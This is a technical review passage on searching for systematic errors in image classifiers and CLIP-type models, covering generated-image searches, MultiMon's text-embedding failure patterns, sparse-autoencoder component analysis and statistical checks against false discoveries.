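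The benchmark is a rather easy test because each planted error coincides exactly with one listed subgroup, and the queries that create it use almost the same words as the prompts that search for it. A natural error may depend on something nobody listed.

More importantly, the benchmark doesn't measure CLIP's own errors. The researchers planted the errors that PromptAttack recovered in CLIP, and they regard any natural weakness of CLIP's encoders as a nuisance in this experiment. All the natural errors they report come from supervised classifiers trained on ImageNet's labels.

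### Minivans labelled as snowplows

Metzen and colleagues tested whether five of these supervised classifiers confused minivans with any of eleven other kinds of vehicle. They excluded the classes most similar to minivans so that the right answer would be clear.

The prompt for small orange minivans seen from the rear in front of a snowy forest produced one of the clearest errors. VGG16, an older convolutional network, labelled 25% of these generated images "snowplow", while ConvNeXt-B did so for only 1%. Since ConvNeXt-B recognised the minivans in the same images, Metzen and colleagues argue that VGG16's mistakes can't be explained by images that don't show a minivan. This evidence is reasonable but indirect, and they also tested the classifiers on a few real photographs.

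ViT-B/16 consistently labelled the images "minivan" when only one of size, colour, weather or background changed. When all four changed together, it labelled 300 of 1,000 images "snowplow", an error that testing one attribute at a time would have missed. Across the prompts, at least three attributes were needed to explain most of the variation in the probability of "snowplow". Metzen and colleagues suggest that snowplows are orange and found in snowy forests more often than minivans are, and that the view from behind hides the front plough that would distinguish them.

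The median could also have hidden the error, since only a quarter of the images got the wrong label. The error was visible because VGG16 had low confidence on many of the others, and its median probability for "snowplow" was 0.317. A zero-shot CLIP classifier is less likely to have low confidence, since even very small differences in similarity produce confident predictions. Anyone who uses PromptAttack on CLIP should therefore record both the median and the share of wrong labels.

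One also has to look at the pictures before describing the subgroup, because they may not match the prompt. The pictures of minivans "from the rear" included both rear and side views. In another search, the generator often left out the people requested in the background, and "lightning" in the prompt usually produced a well-lit scene instead of lightning.

Metzen and colleagues had the same difficulty when they tested whether two other models, trained on a larger version of ImageNet, would label people as apes. For one prompt describing old African men with long hair, the models mislabeled up to 25% of the images. But the generated men looked very similar to one another, so the error may apply to a narrower group than the prompt suggests. The test also considered only these two classes, so the full classifier might have given some of the images a third label.

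### Searching without a list of attributes

*Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning* (Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal, 2022) derives the attributes from the classifier's failures. Its program uses a generator to make ordinary pictures of a class, such as flies, and collects those that the classifier gets badly wrong. It groups these by wrong label and visual similarity, and a captioning model describes each group. The program then generates new pictures from the description and checks whether the classifier fails on them more often than on ordinary pictures of the class. If so, the program tries the description's sentences one by one and drops adjectives to find a short description that still produces the failures.

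This search found that a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet is more likely to label flies "bee" when they are on flowers, with the rate rising from 0.0014% to 0.72%. It is also more likely to label crayfish "chainlink fence" when they are in nets, with the rate rising from 0.00047% to 1.73%. The rates rose by factors of about 500 and 3,700 but are still low. Neither would count as a systematic error under the ten-point margin that Eyuboglu and colleagues use.

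Error rates on generated images may poorly predict error rates on real images, though. On ImageNet's own test images, the ResNet-50 failed on 8% of the flies and 18% of the crayfish, compared with less than 1% of the ordinary generated pictures of each. Wiles and colleagues think the generator produces unusually typical examples.

They also checked 36 further descriptions against photographs from Google Image Search, using five ResNet-50s. In six cases, the error was more frequent on photographs that matched the description. For jeeps, for example, adding "parked in the snow" raised the rate of "snowplow" labels from 5.84% to 21.89%, similar to the minivan result. In the other 30 cases, the error did not occur on the photographs, with or without the added condition. Wiles and colleagues downloaded only 100 photographs per query, presumably too few to see the rarer errors, but most of the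 36 findings remain unconfirmed.

An open-ended search can require a very large number of images. To collect 20 flies that the ResNet-50 labelled "bee", Wiles and colleagues generated 1.4 million ordinary pictures of flies, about seventy times as many images as in the whole minivan study. The search can also miss conditions that the generator rarely produces unprompted. For Persian cats, it found that a green background raised the failure rate from 0.11% overall to 0.64%. When the researchers instead asked for cats walking in the snow, the rate was 8.15%.

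A written list is therefore better when users know the conditions the classifier must work in, such as the weather and viewpoints a traffic camera will encounter. It also makes a negative result more useful, because users can state exactly which combinations the search tested. If nobody knows which attributes matter, an open-ended search can suggest some, as long as the failures are common enough to appear in ordinary pictures. Those attributes can then go on a list for PromptAttack.

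The generator has to be able to draw the combination of attributes being tested. *FailureAtlas* (2025) applies the same kind of search to text-to-image models and maps the combinations of objects and attributes that they often get wrong. Such a map could help a tester remove unsuitable prompts before generating images.

### Attribute searches on CLIP itself

Later studies have varied attributes to look for CLIP's natural errors. In the simplest case, *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names* (2026) changes only the colour of fruit. A zero-shot CLIP classifier's accuracy fell from 81.02% on the standard test images to 51.25% on the recoloured ones. The classifier tended to confuse a yellow aubergine, for instance, with other yellow things such as lemons. Adding attribute words to the class prompts raised accuracy on the recoloured images to only 55.09%.

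Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) varied more attributes in *Concept Regions Matter* by editing real photographs. They took 50 images from each of 33 ImageNet classes and used an image-editing model to place each object in 20 backgrounds. This gave 33,000 images, and further changes to size, viewpoint, orientation and position brought the total to 396,000. Changing the background lowered the accuracy of a CLIP ViT-B/16 by an average of 23.78 percentage points. Accuracy barely fell for some classes but fell by more than 50 points for others, so an average over classes is not enough to find systematic errors.

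Changes of size and viewpoint reduced accuracy even more. OpenAI's ViT-B/16 correctly classified 52.2% of the images with new backgrounds, but only 25.0% when the size also changed and 26.1% when the viewpoint did. The 17 other CLIP-type models in the study showed the same pattern.

To test whether CLIP recognises many objects by their backgrounds, Agarwal and colleagues blocked parts of each image inside the network and measured how much the similarity to the predicted class fell. By this measure, the background caused only 15.6% of the errors that OpenAI's ViT-B/16 made on images with new backgrounds. Confusion between similar classes accounted for 43.7%. Editing the images may also have made some objects harder to recognise, which would lower accuracy even for a classifier that ignored the background.

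The closest counterpart to a search over combinations is *HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025), which tested CLIP on ImageNet photographs of five kinds of bear. They used GPT, rather than an expert, to list attributes of the bear, the background and the whole image, and then to tag every photograph. Their program looks for combinations of attributes on which accuracy is low. It skips any group of fewer than ten photographs and all of its subgroups, since adding an attribute can never make a group larger. This pruning and a faster way of counting made the search about 510 times as fast as trying every combination of four attributes.

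For CLIP, the program found 499 combinations of three attributes on which accuracy was more than 20 points below average. There may be fewer than 499 separate weaknesses, because a photograph with 20 tagged attributes belongs to 1,140 groups of three, so a few difficult photographs can produce many overlapping groups. Some of the groups may also be due to chance. A classifier that is right 80% of the time has a 12% chance of getting at least four out of ten photographs wrong. The search used existing photographs, so it could not test the rare combinations that PromptAttack generates.

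Chen and colleagues also ran the search on a supervised ResNet18 and on BLIP, another vision-language model. The worst 10% of combinations for each of the three models overlapped by only 31% on average. VGG16's mistaking orange minivans in the snow for snowplows is therefore weak evidence that CLIP does the same, and the prompts would have to be run again on CLIP to find out.

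## Searching CLIP's text embeddings and internal components

The searches described so far run a classifier on images and check its labels. But a zero-shot CLIP classifier chooses its label by comparing embeddings, so one can also look for errors in the embeddings themselves. Two papers describe such searches, neither of which needs an image generator. *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models* (Tong, Jones and Steinhardt, 2023) looks for sentences that CLIP's text encoder fails to tell apart. *From What to How* (Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues, 2025) splits an image's embedding into parts and measures how much each part adds to the similarity with a class name.

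### Sentences that CLIP treats as the same

If two sentences with different meanings get nearly the same embedding, then any system that uses these embeddings will probably treat at least one of the sentences wrongly. MultiMon, the program that Tong and colleagues built on this idea, compares every pair of sentences in a large collection. It measures whether their meanings differ with a second text encoder, DistilRoBERTa, which has nothing to do with CLIP. For two sentences s and s′, the selection rule is:

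keep the pairs with cos_ref(s, s′) < 0.7, then take the 150 with the highest cos_CLIP(s, s′).

The second encoder has the same role as the comparison classifier in DiG-IN, and the same weakness. If neither encoder captures a difference in meaning, the pair has a high reference similarity and MultiMon discards it. The threshold also removes many useful pairs. Tong and colleagues set it low to exclude near-duplicates, although they note that many sentences with different meanings have a reference similarity above 0.7.

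The search used captions from MS-COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs, and sentences from SNLI, a dataset of short sentences written for research on logical inference. The limit is 150 pairs because that is how many fit into a language model's prompt. The language model reads the pairs and describes general patterns in them, such as "negation". It then receives one description at a time and writes 82 new pairs of that kind. A new pair counts as a success if its CLIP similarity is above 0.88, and the success rate is the share of the 82 that succeed.

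GPT-4 named 14 patterns in the two collections, Claude v1.3 named 11 and GPT-3.5 named 8. These are GPT-4's patterns, with the success rates of the pairs it wrote for them:

| Pattern | What differs between the sentences | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | Whether something happens or not | 100% |
| Quantifiers | "Few", "some" or "many" | 98.7% |
| Temporal differences | Past, present or future | 96.2% |
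| Semantic roles | Who does what to whom | 91.5% |
| Absence or presence | Whether an object is there | 91.5% |
| Spatial relations | Where things are | 89.6% |
| Subtle differences | Nuance or connotation | 86.6% |
| Numerical differences | The number of people or objects | 72.0% |
| Near synonyms | Words with similar meanings | 65.9% |
| Granularity | The intensity of an action | 62.5% |
| Subject identity | Gender, age or species | 62.2% |
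| Actions and states | What the subject is doing | 41.5% |
| Attributes | Colour, size and so on | 35.3% |
| Homonyms | The sense of an ambiguous word | 1.2% |

Writing new pairs is a sensible check, because a language model can find a pattern in any 150 examples. But the success rate depends on the model that writes the pairs as well as on CLIP. Given the same description of the quantifier pattern, GPT-4 wrote pairs that succeeded 98.7% of the time, compared with 65.8% for Claude and 0% for GPT-3.5. A low rate may therefore mean only that the pairs were poor.

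GPT-4 needed the sentence pairs to find most of the patterns. Without them, it named only two of the 14, homonyms and subtle differences, and the average success rate was 29.3%. The homonym pattern may therefore come from GPT-4's general knowledge rather than from the 150 pairs.

MultiMon can also target one application. Tong and colleagues define the relevance rate as the share of new pairs that a yes-or-no classifier, here GPT-3.5, labels relevant to the application. When they selected only sentence pairs whose difference mattered for self-driving cars, GPT-4 found five patterns, with an average success rate of 87.5% and an average relevance rate of 98.5%. GPT-3.5 also selected the pairs, so the high relevance rate partly reflects GPT-3.5's consistency with itself. When they kept the 14 original patterns and only asked for examples about self-driving, the averages were 74.6% and 95.0%.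 For the mobile game Pokémon Go, which neither collection covers, the averages were 66.9% and 82.5%.

### Why a text error may not affect photographs

To check whether these errors matter, Tong and colleagues generated images from 100 of MultiMon's pairs and 100 from a baseline that started with random caption pairs, giving each pair to one of four text-to-image systems. Two of the researchers judged the pictures without knowing which method had produced the text. At least one picture was wrong for 80% of MultiMon's pairs and 20.5% of the baseline's. Tong and colleagues also used these results to choose the 0.88 similarity threshold, because the failure rate jumped to about 65% there.

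An error in the text embedding can pass directly into a generated picture, because an image generator starts from that embedding. In classification, which starts with a photograph, two prompts with similar embeddings can cause confusion only if both are on the class list. ImageNet's classes are nouns, and no two differ by a negation or by "few" and "many". The danger is greater with lists that people write themselves. For example, sorting photographs into "a worker wearing a helmet" and "a worker not wearing a helmet" relies on negation, and all of GPT-4's new pairs for that pattern succeeded.

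Even in that case, CLIP may still separate the photographs. Let t₁ and t₂ be the embeddings of the two prompts and x the embedding of the photograph, all scaled to length 1. The first class's score exceeds the second's by x · (t₁ − t₂). This difference is at most the length of t₁ − t₂, which is √(2 − 2c) if c is the cosine between the prompts. For c = 0.95, the limit is 0.32. With two classes, a difference of 0.03 is enough for a probability of 95%, so very similar prompts still allow a confident and correct answer.

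The classifier's accuracy depends on the direction of t₁ − t₂. A small difference between the prompts is enough if it points in the direction in which the two kinds of photographs differ, but even a large difference is useless if it's perpendicular to that direction. Comparing texts with other texts can't show whether the directions match, so MultiMon's patterns are suggestions for what to test on photographs.

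Comparing texts can also miss an error. The class name "crane" has a single embedding, whether the user means the bird or the machine. MultiMon compares two different sentences, so it can't detect that one word matches two unrelated kinds of photographs. Its use of sentences may also help explain the low success rate for homonyms, since the other words in a sentence usually make the meaning clear.

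### Splitting an image's embedding into components

Splitting an image's embedding into parts helps show why a photograph matches a class name. In *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024) divided the embedding by network structure, into contributions from image patches, layers and attention heads. They found that many heads specialise in one property, such as location or shape. Dreyer and colleagues instead learn the division from data, which gives many more parts.

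They train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild a vector by adding up a few directions from a large stock. Let h be the vector that CLIP's image encoder produces after its last transformer block, just before the final normalisation and projection turn it into the image embedding. The autoencoder writes it as

h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a₃₀₀₀₀v₃₀₀₀₀ + b + ε.

The directions v_i have length 1 and are the same for every image, while the activations a_i differ between images. The vector b is constant, and ε is the part that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. For each image, the autoencoder sets all but the 64 largest activations to zero, so it describes a photograph by at most 64 of 30,000 components. Ideally, each component stands for one thing that a person can recognise by looking at the images on which the component is most active.

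In the ViT-L/14 model, 17,455 components were active often enough to study, but for most of them the images with the highest activations didn't look much alike. Strongly active components were usually easier to interpret. An important feature may also lack a component of its own, since part of it may be left in ε.

The next step is to measure how much a component contributes to a match. Let y be the cosine similarity between the image and a class prompt t. The relevance of component j is the amount by which y would fall if a_j were zero. Dreyer and colleagues estimate it from the gradient:

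R_j = y − y(with a_j = 0) ≈ a_j · ∂y/∂a_j

One backward pass gives this estimate for all the components at once. If one ignores a small bias in the normalisation, it works out as

R_j ≈ w_j · [cos(v′_j, t) − y · cos(v′_j, x)].

Here x is the image embedding, v′_j is the component's direction after the projection, and w_j is the length of the component's contribution relative to the length of x. The first cosine measures how well the component matches the text. The subtracted term is needed because cosine similarity ignores length. A component that points in exactly the same direction as x lengthens the embedding without turning it towards the text, so the formula correctly gives it a relevance of zero.

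To test these scores, Dreyer and colleagues removed components in order of estimated relevance and measured how far the similarity fell. They also removed all the components and put them back in the same order. Overall, gradient-based scores predicted the effects best. Ranking components by activation alone worked poorly, because a component can be strongly active and add nothing to the match with the text.

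### From an unusual component to a candidate error

High relevance alone is no cause for suspicion. A component for feathers should add to the similarity between a photograph of a crane and the name of the bird. The search therefore compares each component's relevance with what is normal for the class:

z = (R_j − μ_j) / σ_j

The mean μ_j and standard deviation σ_j come from photographs that show the class. If z is above 3 on another photograph, the component adds much more to the match than usual. The search on ImageNet runs as follows.

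1. Take every fifth image from the training set, which gives about 256,000 images.
2. For each class, calculate μ_j and σ_j for every component on the roughly 200 images labelled with that class.
3. From the images labelled with other classes, keep those that match the class prompt well. Their similarity must be above the average for the class's own images minus 1.5 standard deviations.
4. Calculate z on these images and flag every component that scores above 3 and is active at least ten times.
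5. Look at the images behind each flagged component and decide whether they show an error, and of what kind.

"Crane" is one of the ambiguous names that Dreyer and colleagues found in this way. They give no scores for single cases, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose the class is the bird, and a photograph of a building site has a similarity of 0.27 to the prompt "crane". One active component responds to the long steel arms of construction cranes. Its relative length is 0.2, and its cosine is 0.25 with the prompt and 0.5 with the image embedding. Its relevance is then 0.2 × (0.25 − 0.27 × 0.5) = 0.023. On photographs of the bird, its relevance has a mean of 0.001 and a standard deviation of 0.002, so z is 11 and the program flags the component. A reviewer opens the images, sees construction cranes and records the word as ambiguous.

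The gradient gives only an approximation. In this example, setting the activation to zero and recalculating the cosine would lower the similarity by 0.030, rather than the estimated 0.023. An image has at most 64 active components, so it's easy to calculate the exact values for the flagged cases.

A score above 3 is also weaker evidence than it would be if relevance followed a normal distribution, where only about one value in 740 would be that high. Most components are inactive on most images, so their relevance is usually exactly zero. Suppose a component is active on just one of the 200 class images, with a relevance of 0.01. The standard deviation is then only 0.0007, and a relevance of 0.003 on another image gives a z of about 4. Dreyer and colleagues suggest that a large sample would also justify the rule, but a larger sample makes only the average more normally distributed, not the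 individual scores. A flag therefore means that the component's relevance is unusual for the class, but its contribution may still be tiny.

More importantly, the search looks for images that match the wrong class well, but it doesn't check which label the classifier chooses. These images may match the correct class even better. If a component adds 0.023 to the similarity with both "crane" and the correct class, it has no effect on the choice between them. This is easy to check for a fixed image by subtracting the component's relevance for one class from its relevance for the other. Until someone does this, a flagged component is only loosely a candidate error.

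The program carries out the first four steps by itself, but steps 2 and 3 need labels, which come from ImageNet. People did the reviewing and the sorting into kinds. Dreyer and colleagues don't report how many flagged components they rejected. MultiMon needs no labels, and its only manual step was judging the generated pictures.

The component search also uses existing photographs, so it can't find an error on a subgroup that ImageNet lacks. But it covers far more images than a search through one class's validation images, because it compares each class prompt with training photographs of all the other classes.

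### Four kinds of failure

Dreyer and colleagues ran the search on a ViT-B/16 model and sorted the results into four kinds:

- 76 cases involved ambiguous words such as "crane".
- 78 involved compound nouns such as "Egyptian cat".
- 21 involved writing in the image.
- 57 involved spurious visual cues, meaning things that often appear with the class but are not part of it.

The 57 may include 50 spurious cues that earlier research on ImageNet had already identified. Dreyer and colleagues tested for these 50 but don't make clear whether they counted them. If they did, the search found only seven new ones.

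The large number of compound nouns supports what Augustin and colleagues suspected about "waffle iron" and "steel arch bridge", since two very different searches both found class names made of several words.

For each case, Dreyer and colleagues collected the misleading images and tested how well different models separate them from images that do show the class. Their measure, the "spurious AUC", is an area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It is the probability that a randomly chosen image of the class scores higher than a randomly chosen misleading image, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. A second measure, the "valid AUC", uses images from all the other classes instead of the misleading ones. These measures don't depend on which label the classifier chooses, so they are not error rates.

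They also trained linear classifiers on the same image embeddings, using labelled images in place of class names. These classifiers did much better than text prompts on ambiguous words and on images containing writing. The image embeddings must therefore contain the difference between the bird and the machine, and the problem is in how they match the text. On spurious cues, the linear classifiers did worse than the text prompts, perhaps because they learned some of the cues from ImageNet's labelled photographs.

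#### The effect of richer prompts

If the text causes the errors, better text should reduce them. Dreyer and colleagues started with short names, which omit everything after the first comma in ImageNet's class name. They then tried the full names, the average of three templates such as "an image of a …", and both together. The table gives the change in spurious AUC, with standard errors.

| Kind of failure | Templates | Full class name | Both |
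|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous words | +0.020 ± 0.032 | +0.135 ± 0.028 | +0.151 ± 0.028 |
| Compound nouns | −0.001 ± 0.022 | +0.060 ± 0.020 | +0.055 ± 0.021 |
| Writing in the image | +0.063 ± 0.033 | +0.068 ± 0.038 | +0.117 ± 0.033 |
| Spurious cues | −0.002 ± 0.011 | −0.001 ± 0.011 | −0.005 ± 0.012 |

Full names helped most with ambiguous words, as expected, because an additional name can settle which sense is meant. The smaller gain for compound nouns agrees with Kumar and colleagues' finding that example captions raised CLIP's accuracy on them. Templates such as "an image of" don't clarify an ambiguous word's meaning, and they made no clear difference for those words. Dreyer and colleagues suggest that a longer prompt helps when an image contains writing because a short word in the image then matches a smaller part of the prompt.

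Changing the wording had no effect on spurious cues. A better class name is therefore unlikely to remove a candidate error of this kind, though it is the obvious first thing to try when a word is ambiguous. It's debatable whether "crane" is an error by CLIP, since a person given only that word might also accept a picture of the machine. ImageNet has separate classes for the bird and the machine, and if a user calls both of them "crane", their prompts have identical embeddings and no classifier of this type can tell them apart.

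Richer prompts don't solve the whole problem, however, because the original search found all its cases using the full class labels.

#### The effect of model size

The models in the comparison range from ViT-B/32 to ViT-H/14. B, L and H stand for base, large and huge, and the number is the width in pixels of the patches the model divides an image into. Dreyer and colleagues found that larger models consistently had higher spurious and valid AUCs, but even the largest still had trouble with all this.

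It's hard to say how much of the improvement comes from size. The ViT-H/14 was trained on a different dataset from the others, although there are ViT-B/32, ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14 models that were all trained on DataComp-XL. The test also uses images that misled the ViT-B/16, which puts that model at a disadvantage against all the others. A larger model may make errors of its own on images outside the test, and finding them would require repeating the search on that model. Chen and colleagues found little overlap between different models' worst groups, which suggests that such errors could matter a great deal.

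#### Changing the image to check a component

In a medical example, Dreyer and colleagues also changed the images. They trained a linear classifier to recognise melanoma from the embeddings of WhyLesion-CLIP, a version of CLIP for photographs of skin lesions. Two of its most relevant components responded to red or pink colouring in the background, which counted as evidence against melanoma. When the researchers made the images redder, accuracy fell from 80.5% to 59.9% on melanomas and rose from 68.1% to 82.8% on other lesions. This confirms that colour affects the answer, which relevance scores alone could not establish. The classifier was trained on labelled examples, so the result doesn't apply directly to zero-shot classification, but one could check a flagged component of a zero-shot classifier in the same way.

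### Whether newer models have the same faults

SigLIP 2 is a more recent family of models that, like CLIP, embed images and texts separately and compare them. There is good evidence that it shares at least one fault on MultiMon's list, confusing spatial relations. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou (2026), in *Discarded or Unreachable?*, tested ten models, including three sizes of SigLIP 2, on real photographs of two objects side by side. In one test, a caption saying which object is on the left has to match the photograph better than it matches the photograph's mirror image. After subtracting the models' general preference for unmirrored photographs, the three SigLIP 2 models scored 0.490, 0.505 and 0.500, where 0.5 is chance. The other seven models did no better.

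The image embeddings nevertheless contained information about left and right. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou isolated the part of the embedding that changes when the photograph is mirrored and trained a linear classifier on it. For the SigLIP 2 models, the classifier was correct 83% to 94% of the time. The problem is that t₁ − t₂, the difference between the embeddings of a "left" caption and a "right" caption, is almost perpendicular to the difference between the image embeddings, with a cosine no larger than 0.08 for any of the ten models. In this case the text error does carry over to photographs.

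Rewording captions helps much less with left and right than with ambiguous names. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou searched a million captions for a pair that would separate left from right. For nine of the ten models, including all three SigLIP 2 models, the best pair performed near chance on new photographs. In pictures made by pasting two objects onto a plain background, the image embeddings of nine models had also lost most of the left-right information, although the features of individual patches still contained it. A component search that starts from the final embedding can't recover information the embedding has lost.

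These results are about left and right, which rarely matter for a list of nouns such as ImageNet's. They don't show whether SigLIP 2 confuses the two kinds of crane or mistakes writing in a picture for the picture's subject. Testing this with the component search would require training a new autoencoder, which took Dreyer and colleagues 3 to 16 hours per model. The method would also need some adaptation, because SigLIP 2 forms its image embedding with an attention layer instead of from the class token that Dreyer and colleagues split into components.

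## How a search reports errors that do not exist

Every search described so far produces a list of candidate errors, some of which will be false discoveries. Sometimes the pictures don't show what the tester thinks they show. Sometimes the search has tried so many subgroups that the classifier seems to do badly on a few by chance, or it has selected only the classifier's mistakes. A tester can check for most of these problems with little effort before collecting any photographs.

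### Faults in the generated images

PromptAttack takes the correct label from the prompt, so when a picture doesn't match its prompt, a correct answer can be counted as an error. Metzen and colleagues distinguish three ways a generated picture can be faulty.

| Fault | Their term | Effect on the search | Cheap screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| The object is missing | Out-of-class | A correct answer counts as an error | Look for the object in all the pictures, not only the misclassified ones |
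| A requested attribute is missing | Out-of-subgroup | The error may be real, but the description of the subgroup is wrong | Check each attribute in the prompt against the pictures |
| The picture looks like no real photograph | Out-of-distribution | The classifier may fail only on generated pictures | Compare with pictures from a plain prompt for the same class |

Sixteen pictures fit on one screen, so a person can check a candidate error in a minute or two and recalculate the error rate using only the pictures that show the intended object. Suppose a classifier mislabels 7 of 16 pictures that are supposed to show minivans, but 5 of those 7 contain no minivan. Removing those 5 lowers the error rate from 7 in 16 (44%) to 2 in 11 (18%).

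Metzen and colleagues also tested a plain prompt, and their classifiers labelled the ordinary generated minivans correctly and with high confidence. The errors therefore did not occur simply because the pictures were generated. But a generator may draw a small orange minivan in a snowy forest less convincingly than it draws an ordinary minivan.

Their other protection, the median loss, fails when most of the pictures for a prompt are bad, which can happen even if most of the generator's output is sound. Suppose that 30% of the pictures for every prompt lack the object. By chance, about 2.6% of prompts will get nine or more such pictures out of 16, which is enough to push the median loss close to 1. A search over 1,230 combinations would then produce about 32 false discoveries, all near the top of the ranking.

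Metzen and colleagues acknowledge that there is "no reliable way" to recognise such cases without an oracle that knows the right answer, such as a person. They add that moderate changes to the prompts were enough to prevent such cases in their own experiments. Part of their evidence is that a second classifier classified the pictures correctly.

### What a second classifier can show

The second classifier was ConvNeXt-B, which labelled only 1% of the orange minivans "snowplow", compared with 25% for VGG16.

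A classifier can predict an object that isn't there, though. Augustin and colleagues altered pictures of a fireboat and an alligator to strengthen a feature that a classifier associates with great white sharks. Only the surface of the water changed, and no part of a shark appeared, but the classifier classified the pictures as "great white shark". A second classifier, such as ConvNeXt-B, could similarly predict a minivan from a setting where minivans are common. This is unlikely for the pictures of minivans, because a snowy forest is more closely associated with snowplows. ConvNeXt-B's predictions are therefore fairly good evidence that the minivans were there.

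They are much weaker evidence that the pictures were sound in other ways. ConvNeXt-B can recognise a minivan even if the picture shows its side and the prompt specified its rear, and it may classify a picture correctly when an oddity of the generator makes VGG16 misclassify it.

Results on real photographs were very different. Metzen and colleagues picked 16 photographs from LAION-5B that matched the prompt. VGG16 labelled 8 of them "snowplow" and ConvNeXt-B labelled 6. If ConvNeXt-B's true error rate on such photographs were 1%, the chance of six or more errors in 16 would be less than one in 100 million. The error was probably not a false discovery, since it also appeared on real photographs, but the generated pictures greatly understated its rate for ConvNeXt-B. The large difference between the two classifiers on generated pictures also nearly vanished on the photographs. Sixteen hand-picked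 photographs are too few to give a precise rate, and the way Metzen and colleagues found them may have favoured difficult ones.

If both classifiers fail on a picture, the picture may be faulty or the classifiers may share a weakness. Discarding all such pictures would also discard the errors that CLIP shares with other models.

An object detector can do some of the checking. Singh, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Discovery and Assessment of Interpretable Systematic Errors in Semantic Segmentation*, used one on models that label every pixel of a driving scene. They cut out each region that a model had labelled as a person and gave it to a detector that accepts the name of an object as text. If the detector found no person, they counted the region as an error.

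Because the detector makes mistakes too, a captioning model then described each region, and the program measured how similar the caption was to a phrase about people. It subtracted this similarity from two measures of how closely the region matched its neighbours, and kept the regions with a high combined score. Combining the scores is risky because regions that resemble one another closely enough could pass even if they show people. Someone who uses a detector to screen generated pictures should first check whether the object is present, and measure the similarity between regions separately.

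### Patterns left by the optimisation

Images from DiG-IN and DASH can also contain adversarial patterns, which raise the score but mean nothing to a person. Augustin and colleagues compared methods for making images that strongly activate a chosen neuron in a classifier. An older method reached higher activations than DiG-IN, but its images consisted mostly of artificial patterns.

A warning sign is a final picture that looks almost the same as the starting picture but gets a very different probability. A quick test is to blur the picture slightly, or save it as a heavily compressed JPEG, and classify it again. Random crops and added noise are less useful because DiG-IN already applies both during the search and may have produced a pattern that survives them.

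Another test is to describe the picture in words and give the description to the generator as an ordinary prompt. This skips the optimisation, which can add patterns that mislead CLIP. If CLIP labels most of twenty stone arch bridges generated this way "steel arch bridge", the error doesn't depend on those patterns. If CLIP labels them correctly, the result is ambiguous, since the description may have left out the property that caused the error.

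### Chance findings among many subgroups

Even if every picture is sound, a search that tests many subgroups and reports the worst ones will report some that were merely unlucky. The following example is illustrative. It uses the size of the minivan search, 1,230 subgroups with 16 pictures each, but counts wrong labels instead of taking the median loss. Suppose the classifier's true error rate is 10% on every subgroup, so that there is nothing to find. The binomial distribution then gives these results:

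| Errors in 16 pictures | Probability for one subgroup | Expected number among 1,230 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 0.017 | 20.9 |
| 6 or more | 0.0033 | 4.1 |
| 7 or more | 0.00050 | 0.62 |
| 8 or more | 0.000061 | 0.075 |
| 9 or more | 0.0000059 | 0.0073 |

About four subgroups would have an observed error rate of at least 37.5%, nearly four times the true rate. Someone who saw only those four would probably find a plausible explanation for each.

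#### Testing again on fresh images

The simplest fix is to generate new pictures for the worst subgroups and ignore the old ones. An unlucky subgroup has only a 0.33% chance of getting six or more errors again, so all four would almost certainly drop out. This takes 64 new pictures, compared with 19,680 for the search. The new pictures also give an unbiased estimate of the error rate, whereas the old ones exaggerate it because the search selected the subgroup for having many errors.

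Metzen and colleagues searched with 16 pictures per combination, but they measured the rates of 25% and 30% for minivans labelled "snowplow" on 400 and 1,000 pictures. Chance can't explain rates that high in samples that large.

Fresh pictures don't remove the generator's faults. If most pictures for a prompt lack the object, most of the fresh ones will too. If the tester rewrites the description after seeing the fresh pictures, the new description must be tested on another fresh set.

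#### Raising the threshold

When new images are expensive or unavailable, the tester can demand stronger evidence from the first set. The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable chance of any false alarm by the number of tests. To keep that chance within 5% across 1,230 subgroups, each subgroup needs a p-value of at most 0.05 / 1,230 = 0.000041. A subgroup of 16 images then needs at least nine errors to pass.

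Raising the threshold to nine errors in 16 pictures makes real errors easier to miss. If the classifier gets half of the pictures in a subgroup wrong, the subgroup has only a 40% chance of reaching that threshold. If the threshold is six and the subgroup must reach it again on 16 fresh pictures, the chance of passing both tests is 80%. Retesting on fresh pictures is therefore better whenever a generator can supply them.

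The number of tests must cover everything the tester tried, including discarded prompt templates and classes that produced nothing interesting. Metzen and colleagues checked the same pictures for confusion with eleven other kinds of vehicle, which makes 13,530 comparisons for each classifier.

#### Controlling the false discovery rate

A tester with a long list of reported errors may accept a few false alarms if they make up a small share of the list. Controlling the false discovery rate means keeping the expected share of false alarms below a chosen limit q, usually with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure.

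1. For each of the m subgroups, calculate the p-value, which is the probability of at least as many errors if the subgroup's true error rate were ordinary.
2. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
3. Find the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most k · q / m.
4. Report the first k subgroups.

The number of errors a subgroup needs to be reported depends on how many other subgroups also have many errors. In the example, let q be 10%. If 50 of the 1,230 subgroups have six or more errors, the limit for the fiftieth-smallest p-value is 50 × 0.1 / 1,230 = 0.0041. A subgroup with six errors has a p-value of 0.0033, so the procedure reports all 50, and about four of them are probably false alarms. If only ten subgroups have six or more errors, the limit for the tenth-smallest p-value is 0.0008, and six errors are no longer enough.

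The guarantee holds if the tests are independent, which is a reasonable assumption when each subgroup has its own pictures. The assumption is less clearly reasonable for searches such as HiBug2, in which one photograph belongs to many overlapping groups. The procedure also depends on the ordinary error rate the tester assumes. A small p-value shows that the subgroup's error rate is above that level, but the rate may still be too low to count as a systematic error.

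### Groups selected for their mistakes

Searches that group existing images can mislead even when chance plays no part. In *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) give the example of a classifier that is right on 90% of images of zebras with people. A method that looks for groups with many errors may return only the 10% that the classifier gets wrong. Anyone looking at this group would see zebras with people and an accuracy of zero, and conclude that the classifier always fails on such images. A quick check is to test the classifier on images from the same dataset that fit the description but are outside the group.

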